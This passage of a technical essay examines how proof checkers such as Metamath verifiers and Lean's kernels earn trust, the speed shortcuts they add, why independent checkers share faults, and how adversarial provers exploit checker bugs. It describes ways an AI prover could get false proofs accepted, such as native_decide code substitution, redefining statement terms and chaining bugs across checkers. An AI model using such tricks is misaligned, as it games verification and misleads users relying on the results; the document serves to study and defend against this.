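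The proof file spells out its steps in an order that keeps checking time roughly proportional to the proof's length. In 2019 Carneiro checked a translation of set.mm, with over 34,000 proofs, in 195 milliseconds. The standard libraries of Isabelle, Coq and Lean took over an hour to compile, but he called the comparison unfair because those systems also have to find many of the proof steps, while his verifier receives them in the file. He suggests that with checking this fast, a computer could verify a proof about its operating system every time it starts.

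The verifier has no built-in mathematical axioms. Users supply those of Peano arithmetic, ZFC or any other theory in the `.mm0` file. Carneiro's main goal was to use the system to prove that the verifier's own machine code accepts only valid proofs. He chose to stop at the x86-64 instruction set, which most PCs use, rather than go down to the logic gates. A proof about gates would hold for only one chip design, and most manufacturers keep their designs secret.

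This proof remains unfinished. In July 2026, the project's code repository, *Metamath Zero* by digama0 (Carneiro's username), contained three of the necessary parts: a complete formal specification of the file format and the checking rules, a formal model of x86-64, and the statement of the final theorem. According to the README, a further file will "eventually" contain the proof. Until then, users have a fast verifier with a precise specification, and they rely on the usual reading and testing of the code as evidence that the two match.

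### What a checker can prove about itself

Even a finished proof of this kind could not establish, in the proof assistant's own logic, that its checker accepts only true statements. That would also prove the logic consistent, because the checker would never accept the false statement $0 = 1$. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Such a proof wouldn't be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent logic proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

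Developers can get around the limit in two ways. The first is to prove the logic consistent in a stronger logic, which then has to be trusted. For example, *Models for Metamath* (2016) proves that set.mm's version of ZFC has a model, a structure in which all its axioms are true. A theory with a model is consistent, so if ZFC is consistent, this proof has to assume something that ZFC can't prove. The second is to prove only that the program follows the rules of the logic, not that the rules are consistent. Metamath Zero's final theorem is of the second type.

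So is the theorem that Davis (2009), in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, proved about his system Milawa. Milawa has eleven proof checkers. Level 1 accepts only the most primitive steps, such as replacing a variable with a term, and Davis considers it simple enough for people to judge by reading. Each later level accepts larger steps, and Level 11 works like a simplified version of ACL2, a prover that engineers use to verify hardware. For every level $n$, Davis proved that

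$$\text{Level } n \text{ accepts a proof of } \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \text{a Level 1 proof of } \varphi \text{ exists}.$$

He found these proofs with Level 11, which nobody yet had reason to trust. He then had a program translate them so that Level 1 could check the proof about Level 2, Level 2 the proof about Level 3, and so on. This is *reflection*, in which users prove a procedure correct inside the logic and then run it in place of long proofs. Anyone who trusts Level 1 can therefore trust Level 11. But if Level 1's logic were inconsistent, the theorem would still hold and Level 11 would be just as wrong.

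Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved Level 1 correct too, in *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound* (2015). They used HOL4, a relative of HOL Light. HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, so Gödel's theorem did not rule out the proof. Their result covers the machine code of the Lisp system that Milawa runs on. Users still have to trust HOL4's kernel, the model of the processor, the operating system and the hardware.

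In *Candle* (2022), Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues did something similar for HOL Light itself, rebuilding it on CakeML, a dialect of ML with a verified compiler. They proved, also in HOL4, that every theorem the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. The proof covers whatever tactics a user runs alongside the kernel, and CakeML has no counterpart to `Obj.magic`. With Candle, users no longer have to trust the ML compiler and runtime, the largest entries in HOL Light's trusted base after the kernel. HOL4's logic is about as strong as HOL Light's, so it can't prove HOL Light's logic consistent, and the theorem assumes a large enough universe of sets. CakeML lacks some OCaml features, so users have to adapt HOL Light scripts that rely on them.

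MetaRocq (formerly MetaCoq) is a formal description of Rocq's logic, written in Rocq, with a verified type checker. Sozeau and colleagues, in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (2025), motivate the work by noting that people had found about one critical bug a year in the ordinary kernel. They prove that the new checker accepts a term exactly when the typing rules allow it, assuming that every computation in the logic eventually stops. This assumption would imply that the logic is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem Rocq can't prove it. They describe the result as replacing a trusted code base with a trusted *theory* base. The verified checker leaves out the module system and some typing rules, including the one that treats $f$ and $\lambda x.\,f(x)$ as equal, so it can't yet replace the ordinary kernel for every Rocq project.

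Lean4lean, an independent kernel for Lean, has the least complete correctness proof of these checkers. Carneiro's paper *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that it could check all of Lean's mathematical library and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Carneiro wrote it in Lean, so he can also prove theorems about it there. He wants to prove that it implements Lean's type theory correctly, but the paper describes only the first steps. An earlier pen-and-paper proof of his shows that Lean's logic is consistent if set theory remains consistent when we assume that certain extremely large infinite sets exist, which ZFC can't prove. Finishing the correctness proof would connect this result to a working program.

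Of the four, Milawa and Candle have correctness theorems that cover their machine code, but both use logics simpler than Lean's or Rocq's. Most AI-written proofs today are in Lean, which has no checker with such a theorem.

### Small programs with few readers

The programs that implement Metamath's basic algorithm have had several serious bugs. Megill and Wheeler write in the Metamath book that the algorithm can be assumed bug-free "with a degree of confidence approaching certainty", which may be true of the algorithm itself.

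Levien's 300-line verifier, mmverify.py, had at least one bug by February 2007. Orendorff (2007), in *mmverify.py bug*, reported a file that it accepted and metamath-exe rejected. He also found that an unclosed comment put it in an infinite loop, which nobody fixed until 2022. Giotto (2022), in *Strange behaviour of Metamath*, found a proof that metamath-exe accepted and mmverify.py rejected. The proof supplied the symbol "axiom" where a rule required "hypothesis", a mismatch that a verifier should detect.

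*A curious bug in metamath-exe verification* (House, 2025) reports a worse bug. Metamath-exe did not check whether a number in a proof was too large for the program's number format. House wrote a 224-byte file that used this to prove $\vdash \varphi$ for every formula $\varphi$, with no other assumptions. The bug did not affect mmverify.py, because Python's integers have no upper limit, and a verifier written in Rust explicitly checked for numbers that were too large.

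Two months later, mmverify.py turned out to have an equally bad fault. Goertzel (2025), in *Codex wrote an MM verifier in Go pretty easily [AI Progress Report]*, had asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex for a new verifier, with mmverify.py as a reference. Codex took 40 to 60 minutes, and the result seemed to pass the standard test suite. House read the code and listed 18 faults the same day, then added another. The new verifier let a proof use the hypotheses of other theorems. In the $t = t$ example, the rule `mp` has a hypothesis labelled `min`, which is $\vdash P$. With this fault, anyone can "prove" any formula $P$ with a proof consisting of the single label `min`. A day later, House ran mmverify.py on a test file and found that it had the same fault.

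By then mmverify.py was at least 18 years old, and Metamath's home page listed it among the five verifiers that routinely check set.mm. The discussions by Orendorff, Goertzel and others describe at least eight separate faults in it. In a 300-line program, that is more than 25 faults per thousand lines, over ten times Wiedijk's estimate for production software. The comparison is rough, because developers have changed the program since Levien counted its lines, and most of the faults only meant that it accepted badly formed files or prevented users from checking unfinished proofs. None of the reports describes a theorem in set.mm that depended on one of these faults.

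Nearly all the faults were in the bookkeeping around substitution, such as reading the file and tracking which hypotheses a proof may use. Ordinary testing rarely finds missing checks of this kind. Goto (2023), in *Negative use cases database?*, noticed while writing a verifier that every forgotten check made verification succeed. Tests with correct proofs can't reveal a missing check, so testers need a large collection of incorrect proofs, and Goto asked whether anyone had made one.

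Lean's kernel is far larger than mmverify.py and has had soundness bugs too. According to Lean's release notes, Patrick Hulin used the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to find the one that its developers fixed in July 2026. Many more people use Lean, and more of them look for bugs, so the number of known bugs partly reflects how hard people have searched. A small checker takes less time to search, as House's one-day review of the Go program shows, but somebody still has to search it. A smaller checker seems to be safer only if careful people have read it with a hostile prover in mind.

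A proof of correctness can further reduce what people need to read, from the program to the theorem about it. Goertzel (2026), in *AI-written Metamath verifier take II*, announced a Metamath verifier in Lean, along with proofs that it follows the specification. AI agents had completed the verifier, starting from an earlier project of Carneiro's. It checks set.mm in about 42 seconds, and the project added about 70 new tests to the standard suite. Lean's kernel can check the proofs, but not whether the theorems match the four pages that define Metamath. Goertzel had looked over the main theorems, thought them "probably fine", and called the verifier only "plausibly correct".

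## Trading kernel size for speed in very large proofs

A Metamath verifier only copies and compares symbols, so people writing proofs have to spell out every calculation. Lean's kernel does calculations itself, which makes proofs shorter but the kernel larger. *Trusted codebase size* (Dvořák and van Doorn, 2025) discusses how much code a Lean user has to trust. Van Doorn guessed that the kernel has about 20,000 lines, and believed that its developers had not aimed for the smallest possible size. He put the independent checkers that can handle Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, at 6,000 to 8,000 lines, including code for printing formulas.

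### A million plus a million

In Lean's logic, two rules define addition, where $S(m)$ is the successor of $m$:

$$n + 0 = n \qquad\text{and}\qquad n + S(m) = S(n + m).$$

To add 2 and 2, a checker applies the second rule twice and the first rule once:

$$2 + S(S(0)) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)).$$

To add a million to a million, the kernel has to apply the second rule a million times. Multiplying a million by a million through repeated addition takes about $10^{12}$ steps.

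A built-in routine for big numbers can add numbers up to a million in one step, because they fit into 20 bits. But the routine becomes part of the trusted base. If it gave even one wrong sum, the two rules that define addition would still prove the right one, and a false statement such as $0 = 1$ would follow from the contradiction.

Users can get much of the speed without adding an arithmetic routine to the kernel. They can define binary numbers inside the logic, prove once that binary addition agrees with the slow rules for addition, and then add a million to a million by carrying digits, in about 20 steps. HOL Light handles numbers this way, so its kernel contains no arithmetic. The method becomes slow for larger numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers in binary by the schoolbook method takes about 11 million single-digit multiplications.

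### The Poincaré principle

The mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that $2 + 2 = 4$ calls for a verification rather than a proof. Barendregt named the *Poincaré principle* after him, which holds that computation needs no proof. As a rule for a proof $p$ and two statements $A$ and $B$, it reads

$$\text{if } p \text{ proves } A \text{ and } A \equiv B, \text{ then } p \text{ proves } B,$$

where $A \equiv B$ means that $A$ and $B$ compute to the same result. Lean and Rocq follow this principle. In both, the proof that a million plus a million is two million is a single short term, which claims that the two sides are equal by computation. The checker has to work out how to confirm this. HOL Light doesn't follow the principle.

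Under the Poincaré principle, a short proof can take a long time to check. The website Lean Kernel Arena runs different checkers on the same test proofs. In its results from late November 2026, Lean's official kernel took 0.38 seconds to check a 3.6 MB file of Lean's most basic definitions, but 35.5 seconds, over 90 times as long, to check a 1.2 MB file that involves heavy computation.

What a checker computes first can matter even more. The official kernel took 14 seconds on one 110 KB test, while nano-lean, an independent checker written in Rust, took about a millisecond. Nano-lean presumably avoided a long calculation that the proof didn't need.

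### What each shortcut adds to the trusted base

Lean's `#print axioms` command shows what a theorem assumes. Most of Lean's mathematics rests on three axioms, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks a value from any type that has one, and `Quot.sound` lets users treat related objects as equal. Rocq has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`. Both report logical assumptions, so they miss most of the code that developers add to a kernel for speed. The table lists the main additions, roughly in order of how much code users must trust.

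| Addition | What has to be correct | In an axiom audit |
|---|---|---|
| Caching and sharing | the rules for reusing a result | nothing |
| Big-number arithmetic in Lean | the arithmetic routines, and their match with the definitions | nothing |
| Machine integers in Rocq | the arithmetic, and the laws stated about it | the operations and laws |
| `vm_compute` in Rocq | a bytecode translator and interpreter | nothing |
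| `native_compute` in Rocq | a translator to OCaml, and OCaml's compiler | nothing |
| `native_decide` in Lean | Lean's compiler and runtime, and any code substituted for a definition | an extra axiom |

*Sharing* means storing one copy of an expression that occurs many times. If $x_1 = x_0 + x_0$, $x_2 = x_1 + x_1$ and so on, then 30 short lines define $x_{30}$, which would contain over a billion copies of $x_0$ if written out in full. *Caching* means storing the result of a check for reuse. Bailey and Breitner (2026) discuss several Lean checkers, including one that Breitner wrote and calls naive. That checker timed out on an 11 KB arena test with a repeated subproblem, which the official kernel finished in 33 milliseconds. However, a cached result may no longer apply when it is reused. An expression that contains $x$ may be valid when $x$ is a number but not when $x$ is a list, so the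 checker must store the type of $x$ with the result.

Big-number arithmetic requires more trust because the fast routine has to match the slow definition on every input. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a checker that splits large numbers into 32-bit pieces so that results above $2^{64}$ are exact. A checker can also go wrong by using a fast routine where it should follow the definition in the file. Two arena tests on the function `log2` seem designed to catch this error, and one checker written in Java failed both. An auditor who distrusts the routines can still, in principle, run a checker without them, because Lean's arithmetic functions also have ordinary definitions.

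Rocq's `vm_compute` goes further and speeds up every function a user can define. It translates an expression into *bytecode*, a list of simple instructions for an imaginary machine, and an interpreter runs them. This is much faster than repeatedly searching the expression for parts to simplify. `native_compute` translates the expression into an OCaml program, compiles that into machine code and runs it. Rocq's manual describes it as typically two to five times as fast as `vm_compute`, but compiling takes time, so it saves time only on long computations. The OCaml compiler also becomes part of the trusted base of every theorem whose proof uses `native_compute`, although `Print Assumptions` doesn't show this.

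Lean has a similar pair of tactics. With `decide`, the kernel runs a decision procedure for the statement under its usual rules. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the same procedure, runs it outside the kernel, and accepts the answer through an axiom. In 2025 this axiom was called `Lean.ofReduceBool`, and it appeared in the output of `#print axioms`. Dvořák counted the code that reports the axiom as part of Lean's trusted base, because without that code users couldn't tell which theorems depend on the compiler.

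`native_decide` can prove something false even if the compiler has no bugs, because Lean lets programmers replace a function's compiled code with a faster version without proving that the two agree. Suppose someone defines a constant as "false" and substitutes code that returns "true". The kernel can then prove that the constant is false, `native_decide` can prove that it is true, and any statement follows from the contradiction. An AI prover could learn this trick, but its users can block it by rejecting any proof that depends on the extra axiom `native_decide` adds. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes an independent checker that can be configured to do this.

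Microsoft's verification of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, partly relies on compiled tactics. Anyone who uses those parts of the September 2026 work has to trust compiled code as well as a kernel. The choice is understandable because proofs about cryptographic code often involve long calculations with 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, which are slow in a kernel.

In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, to verify other production cryptographic code, with Lean's kernel checking every proof. Their result still depends on the tools that translate the Rust code into Lean.

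### Speed without a larger kernel

Reflection can make proofs much shorter without any new trusted code. Suppose we want to prove that 1,000 is even from two rules: 0 is even, and if $n$ is even, so is $n + 2$. An ordinary proof applies the second rule 500 times. Instead, we can define a function $e$ with

$$e(0) = \text{true}, \qquad e(1) = \text{false}, \qquad e(n+2) = e(n),$$

and prove once that if $e(n)$ is true, then $n$ is even. The proof for 1,000 now applies this theorem once and leaves the kernel to compute $e(1000)$. The computation still takes about 500 steps, but nobody has to store them or check their types one by one.

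Reflection works best with a kernel that computes quickly, which gives developers a reason to add evaluators such as `vm_compute`. Reflection saves much less in HOL Light, where every computation step still produces a theorem.

A prover can also record *hints*, which let the checker skip a search. To show that 4,294,967,297 isn't prime, a checker could try one divisor after another, but with the hint 641 it needs only one multiplication:

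$$641 \times 6{,}700{,}417 = 4{,}294{,}967{,}297.$$

A wrong hint can only make the check fail, as in proof-carrying code. SAT solvers produce hints for the same purpose in the LRAT certificate format.

Splitting a proof into parts reduces the memory needed and lets several computers work at once. If a theorem $T$ depends on a difficult lemma $L$, one computer can check a proof that $L$ implies $T$, using only the statement of $L$. Another can check the proof of $L$. A person or program must then confirm that both computers used the same $L$ and that no lemma depends on itself through a chain of others. This step belongs to the trusted base unless a single checker eventually receives all the parts together.

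### The four-colour theorem and Flyspeck

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer program that examined more map fragments than anyone could check by hand. A formal proof followed only in 2005, as MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* notes. Georges Gonthier wrote it in Coq, using reflection. He proved in the logic that a program for examining fragments was correct, then ran it on 633 of them inside the proof assistant. People no longer had to trust a separate program, but they had to trust Coq's evaluator.

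The Flyspeck project took the opposite approach. In 1998, Thomas Hales had announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. The referees could not fully check his computer calculations, so he and his collaborators formalised the proof, mostly in HOL Light, and finished in 2014. Checking the thousands of inequalities in these calculations took about 5,000 processor-hours because HOL Light's kernel has no fast arithmetic.

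The Flyspeck project also split the proof. Its main theorem is that the inequalities and a classification of certain graphs together imply the Kepler conjecture. The project checked the inequalities in separate HOL Light sessions and the classification in Isabelle. To accept the conjecture itself, a reader therefore has to trust two kernels and make sure that the classification means the same thing in both systems.

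### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents formalised a proof of the theorem in Lean in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally commented on priorities.

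The result has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and about 13 million lines of code, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. It builds on Mathlib and is more than five times as large. According to Anthropic, about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines come from failed early attempts. This makes no difference to the kernel.

The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps theorem statements and proofs in separate files. This let an agent use a theorem before another agent had proved it, and it reduced the time and memory Lean needed to compile each file. A false statement could not have become a theorem, but all the work built on it would have been wasted, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. They caught several false ones early.

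The finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't depend on `native_decide`. It has passed two different kernels, Lean's own and nanoda. Anthropic counts Comparator and nanoda as two independent external checkers, which slightly overstates their independence, because Reservoir's *Comparator* describes a tool that runs Lean's built-in kernel, with nanoda as an optional extra. Comparator is still useful because it confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

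### How long checking takes

Mathlib gives the best comparison of checkers because so many of them can process all of it. In its exported form it takes up 5.9 GB and has 112 million lines. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* gives these figures, among others:

| Checker | Language | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean4lean | Lean | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB |
| official kernel | C++ | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB |
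| con-leche | Lean | 17.0 min | 4.9 GB |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB |
| kefir | Rust | 5.7 min | 2.5 GB |
| nano-lean | Rust | 63 s | 5.0 GB |

The arena counts the instructions that each checker executes and converts the count to a time, using an assumed speed of six billion instructions per second. The official kernel's 33.7 minutes therefore correspond to about 12 trillion instructions. This method makes results comparable across machines, but it leaves out the time a checker saves by spreading its work over several processor cores.

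Nano-lean is 32 times as fast as the official kernel on the same proofs, so a checker can be made much faster without `native_decide`. Bailey, who wrote nanoda, thinks nanoda is faster than the official kernel because it only has to check proofs and can use simpler data structures. He was less sure whether better caching also helps. Nano-lean also rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the arena and accepted all 150 valid ones. A fast checker can still make mistakes, however. Rpylean checks Mathlib in 96 seconds, but it accepted four of the invalid proofs.

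### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he announced on 20 November 2026, is larger still. The hypothesis says that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, have real part ½, which would reveal a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, the proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files and uses only the three standard axioms. The two largest Lean proofs of 2026 therefore did not use compiled tactics. These tactics seem to matter more for proofs dominated by calculation, such as those about cryptographic code.

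Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every file and published a log of his checks. Nanoda accepted the proof in about 27 minutes 42 seconds and con-leche in about 3 minutes 15 seconds. The gap is surprising because the two take almost the same time to check Mathlib in the arena. Perhaps con-leche used more processor cores, or this proof suits it better. Lean4lean also accepted all the files, though five passed only after Sutherland raised its limit on computation steps.

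Dozens of people independently built the library and obtained the same proof file, the Slovak news agency TASR reports in *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the checkers worked on an inert export, so harmful code in the Lean source files could not affect them. The checkers con-leche and con-ron also come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, subject to the limit set by Gödel's theorem.

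The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof on 21 November, but some checks continued. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), an article on the Russian news site iXBT, reports that the official kernel was still rechecking the full export on 22 November. This was a second pass, since the kernel had already checked each proof during compilation.

As of early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, had not decided whether to award the prize. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The mathematician James Maynard was excited by the result but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

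## Running several independent checkers against an adversarial prover

Lean's official kernel, nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean all accepted Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Four acceptances are better evidence than one, but how much better depends on whether the checkers tend to make the same mistakes and whether anyone built the proof to exploit those mistakes.

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept 1% of false proofs. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept a given false proof is

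$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001,$$

or 0.01%. A third checker of the same quality would reduce it to one in a million. Users who reject a proof whenever any checker rejects it can't accept more false proofs by adding a checker, although they may turn away more valid ones.

The multiplication fails if some false proofs are harder to catch than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a newly written checker accepts the false proof $x$. Averaged over all false proofs, one checker errs with probability $E[\theta]$, and two checkers written separately both err with probability

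$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

Multiplying two checkers' error rates ignores variation in how hard false proofs are to detect. Suppose 98% of false proofs never fool either checker, and the other 2% fool each checker independently half the time. Each checker still has an error rate of 1%, but both accept 0.5% of false proofs, fifty times the rate if their errors were independent across all false proofs. This can happen even if the programmers worked separately.

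### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Engineers relied on the same multiplication in *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system compares the outputs. The Airbus A310, for instance, had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

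Students at two American universities wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification. The programs had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

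If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i} (1-p_j).$$

If the programs had failed independently, their observed failure rates would have produced about 127 joint failures in a million inputs, but there were 1,255. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from California failed 936 times. The expected number of joint failures for this pair was about 0.3, but the California program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginia program failed.

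The student programmers shared misconceptions. A program can test whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from the specification. They concluded that users of N-version programming can't calculate its reliability by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities, but not that the technique is useless.

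Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), repeated the experiment with 69 programs written by AI agents from five vendors, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the two experiments:

| Programs | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
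| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The AI agents' programs failed together less often than the students' did. But the agents' Pascal and Rust programs failed together about 70 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The number of joint failures was almost the same in all three languages, so the same inputs probably caused failures whichever language the agents used.

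Developers can't easily show that their own checkers fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare. If two checkers never fail together in $n$ random tests, the usual 95% upper limit on their joint failure rate is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion tests.

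### One proof that fools two checkers

All these figures apply to false proofs that arrive at random, but a prover that searches for checker bugs can keep trying. Even if the checkers' errors are independent and both accept the same false proof only 0.01% of the time, a prover that submits 10,000 unrelated false proofs has a 63% chance of getting at least one past both checkers.

If one checker skips part of a proof, and another checks that part but misses one kind of mistake, a prover that knows about both bugs can deliberately put that kind of mistake there. Both checkers will then miss it, even though the bugs may be unrelated.

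In 2026, people began to find such bugs using AI models. In March, a researcher working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq's kernel. The researcher found none in Lean's official kernel, but some in alternative Lean kernels. Finding none was weak evidence that the official kernel was sound, for the reason Anderson gave about failed break-ins, and other people found two bugs in it within about four months.

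The first was the bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers released the fix on 22 July. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a hostile program could exploit this bug only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to fake a proof.

The second was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published the AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that later prompted Paulson's complaint about large kernels. Lean's official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda both accepted it. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes much of the developers' account. The official kernel failed to check one expression in the proof. The old version of nanoda checked that expression but skipped one detail in expressions of a certain kind, and the proof used an invalid expression of that kind.

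On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a new version the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and its fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Once a bug in one checker is public, an attacker who finds a bug in another can combine the two against users who haven't updated.

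Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported the relevant code from it. Running both would not have helped against Kumar's proof.

More bugs followed in August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find one, and an OpenAI agent then produced two exploits for it. On 21 August, the developers fixed this and several others in Lean 4.33.1. The release notes from Lean (2026) and the earlier postmortem show which other checkers would have helped:

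| Bug in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| unchecked expression (Collatz) | current version rejects the proof | same bug |
| wrong test for whether something is a proposition | accepted the false proof | probably not affected |
| cached results that depended on the order of earlier checks | rejected both exploits | not stated |
| memory error in Lean's runtime | not affected | uses the same runtime |

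Neither alternative is enough by itself. Nanoda accepted the false proof in the second row despite its separate author and language, and lean4lean shared the bug in the first row. Running up-to-date versions of both would probably have exposed every false proof in the table.

### Checking a hostile proof step by step

Lean's developers built Comparator, which checked the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for proofs from people or AI systems that may be trying to cheat. Lean FRO's *About* gives its launch as June 2026. The procedure, as Reservoir describes it, has six steps:

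1. The recipient writes a challenge file with the exact theorem and a placeholder for the proof, and lists the permitted axioms. They must do this before compiling anything from the prover, because Lean files can run code during compilation, and that code could change the challenge.
2. Comparator compiles the prover's file in a sandbox, where it can read other files but write to little besides the project's build folder.
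3. Another program, also in a sandbox, exports the compiled proof as text. Comparator avoids reading the compiled files itself because Lean loads them directly into memory, where a corrupted file could do damage.
4. Comparator checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition used in it, are the same in the challenge and the solution.
5. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
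6. It replays the exported proof through Lean's kernel, in a process that has never run the prover's code. If the recipient has enabled nanoda, that checks the export too.

The fourth step catches a prover who redefines "prime" and then proves an easier theorem with the same wording. A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from September shows why the fifth matters. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the firm found the underlying bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. One of Lean's string functions gave a different answer in compiled code than in its logical definition, so `native_decide` could be used to prove anything. The kernel was not at fault, and the extra axiom appeared in the proof's list of axioms. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and a fix for the remaining mismatch after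 five days.

The separate process in the last step also protects users from many kernel bugs. The Lean (2026) notes for the 10 August release list twelve kernel changes, including the two July fixes. They describe five of the twelve as soundness repairs, and only two of those five bugs affected Comparator users.

With nanoda enabled, Comparator's guarantee requires at least one of the two kernels to be correct. In the Collatz case, users with the old nanoda had two faulty kernels. Users also have to trust the exporter, the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. The sandbox program had a known vulnerability, and the instructions include a workaround until Linux 7.1 fixes it.

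Comparator can't evaluate answers to challenges that require the prover to supply a definition. If the task is to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, a prover can define its answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that this answer is equivalent to the hypothesis. According to Comparator's documentation, users should therefore have a person or another program examine every such answer.

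Other tools divide the work in similar ways. Reservoir's *lean eval* describes a set of benchmark problems in which solvers may edit only their own proof files, while the statement and settings stay in trusted files. SafeVerify, an alternative to Comparator, works on Lean's compiled files instead of a text export. In a January discussion on Lean Kernel Arena, Jason Rute mentioned that James Hanson had recently found tricks that fooled SafeVerify but not Comparator.

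### The Lean Kernel Arena

Joachim Breitner had opened that discussion to accompany his announcement of the arena. The arena grew from five checkers in February to 36 by late November, when it also had 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 whose correct verdict is unsettled. It ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, and later by speed.

Goto wanted a collection of invalid proofs like this one for Metamath. By February, writing the proofs had already uncovered problems in nanoda and lean4lean. A bug found in one checker can also become a test for all the others. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* covers the type of bug behind the Collatz proof, and in late November one checker still accepted the test.

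Lean Kernel Arena's results also show that checkers can share mistakes. Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine, written in five languages, accepted the same one. Some of the six have related names and probably share a design, so they may come from only four separate projects.

A perfect score in the arena is encouraging but is weak evidence about future attacks. Even if the arena's 97 invalid proofs were a random sample of all false proofs, rejecting all of them would show only that a checker's error rate is probably below 3%. They aren't a random sample, and developers can keep fixing a checker until it passes. The arena also doesn't test sandboxing, export or statement comparison. Breitner deliberately made it a "walled garden" in which a checker only has to judge a text file.

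Lean Kernel Arena has fewer independent designs than entries. Its 36 entries include two versions of the official kernel, and another entry, *sonanoda*, is described as a modified copy of nanoda. Even checkers written from scratch share a source because, as Breitner noted, their authors have little besides the official kernel to use as a specification. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus cite earlier work that found ambiguous or incomplete specifications to be an important cause of shared faults. A full written specification of Lean's rules might therefore do more for independence than another checker would.

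### Choosing a different kind of checker

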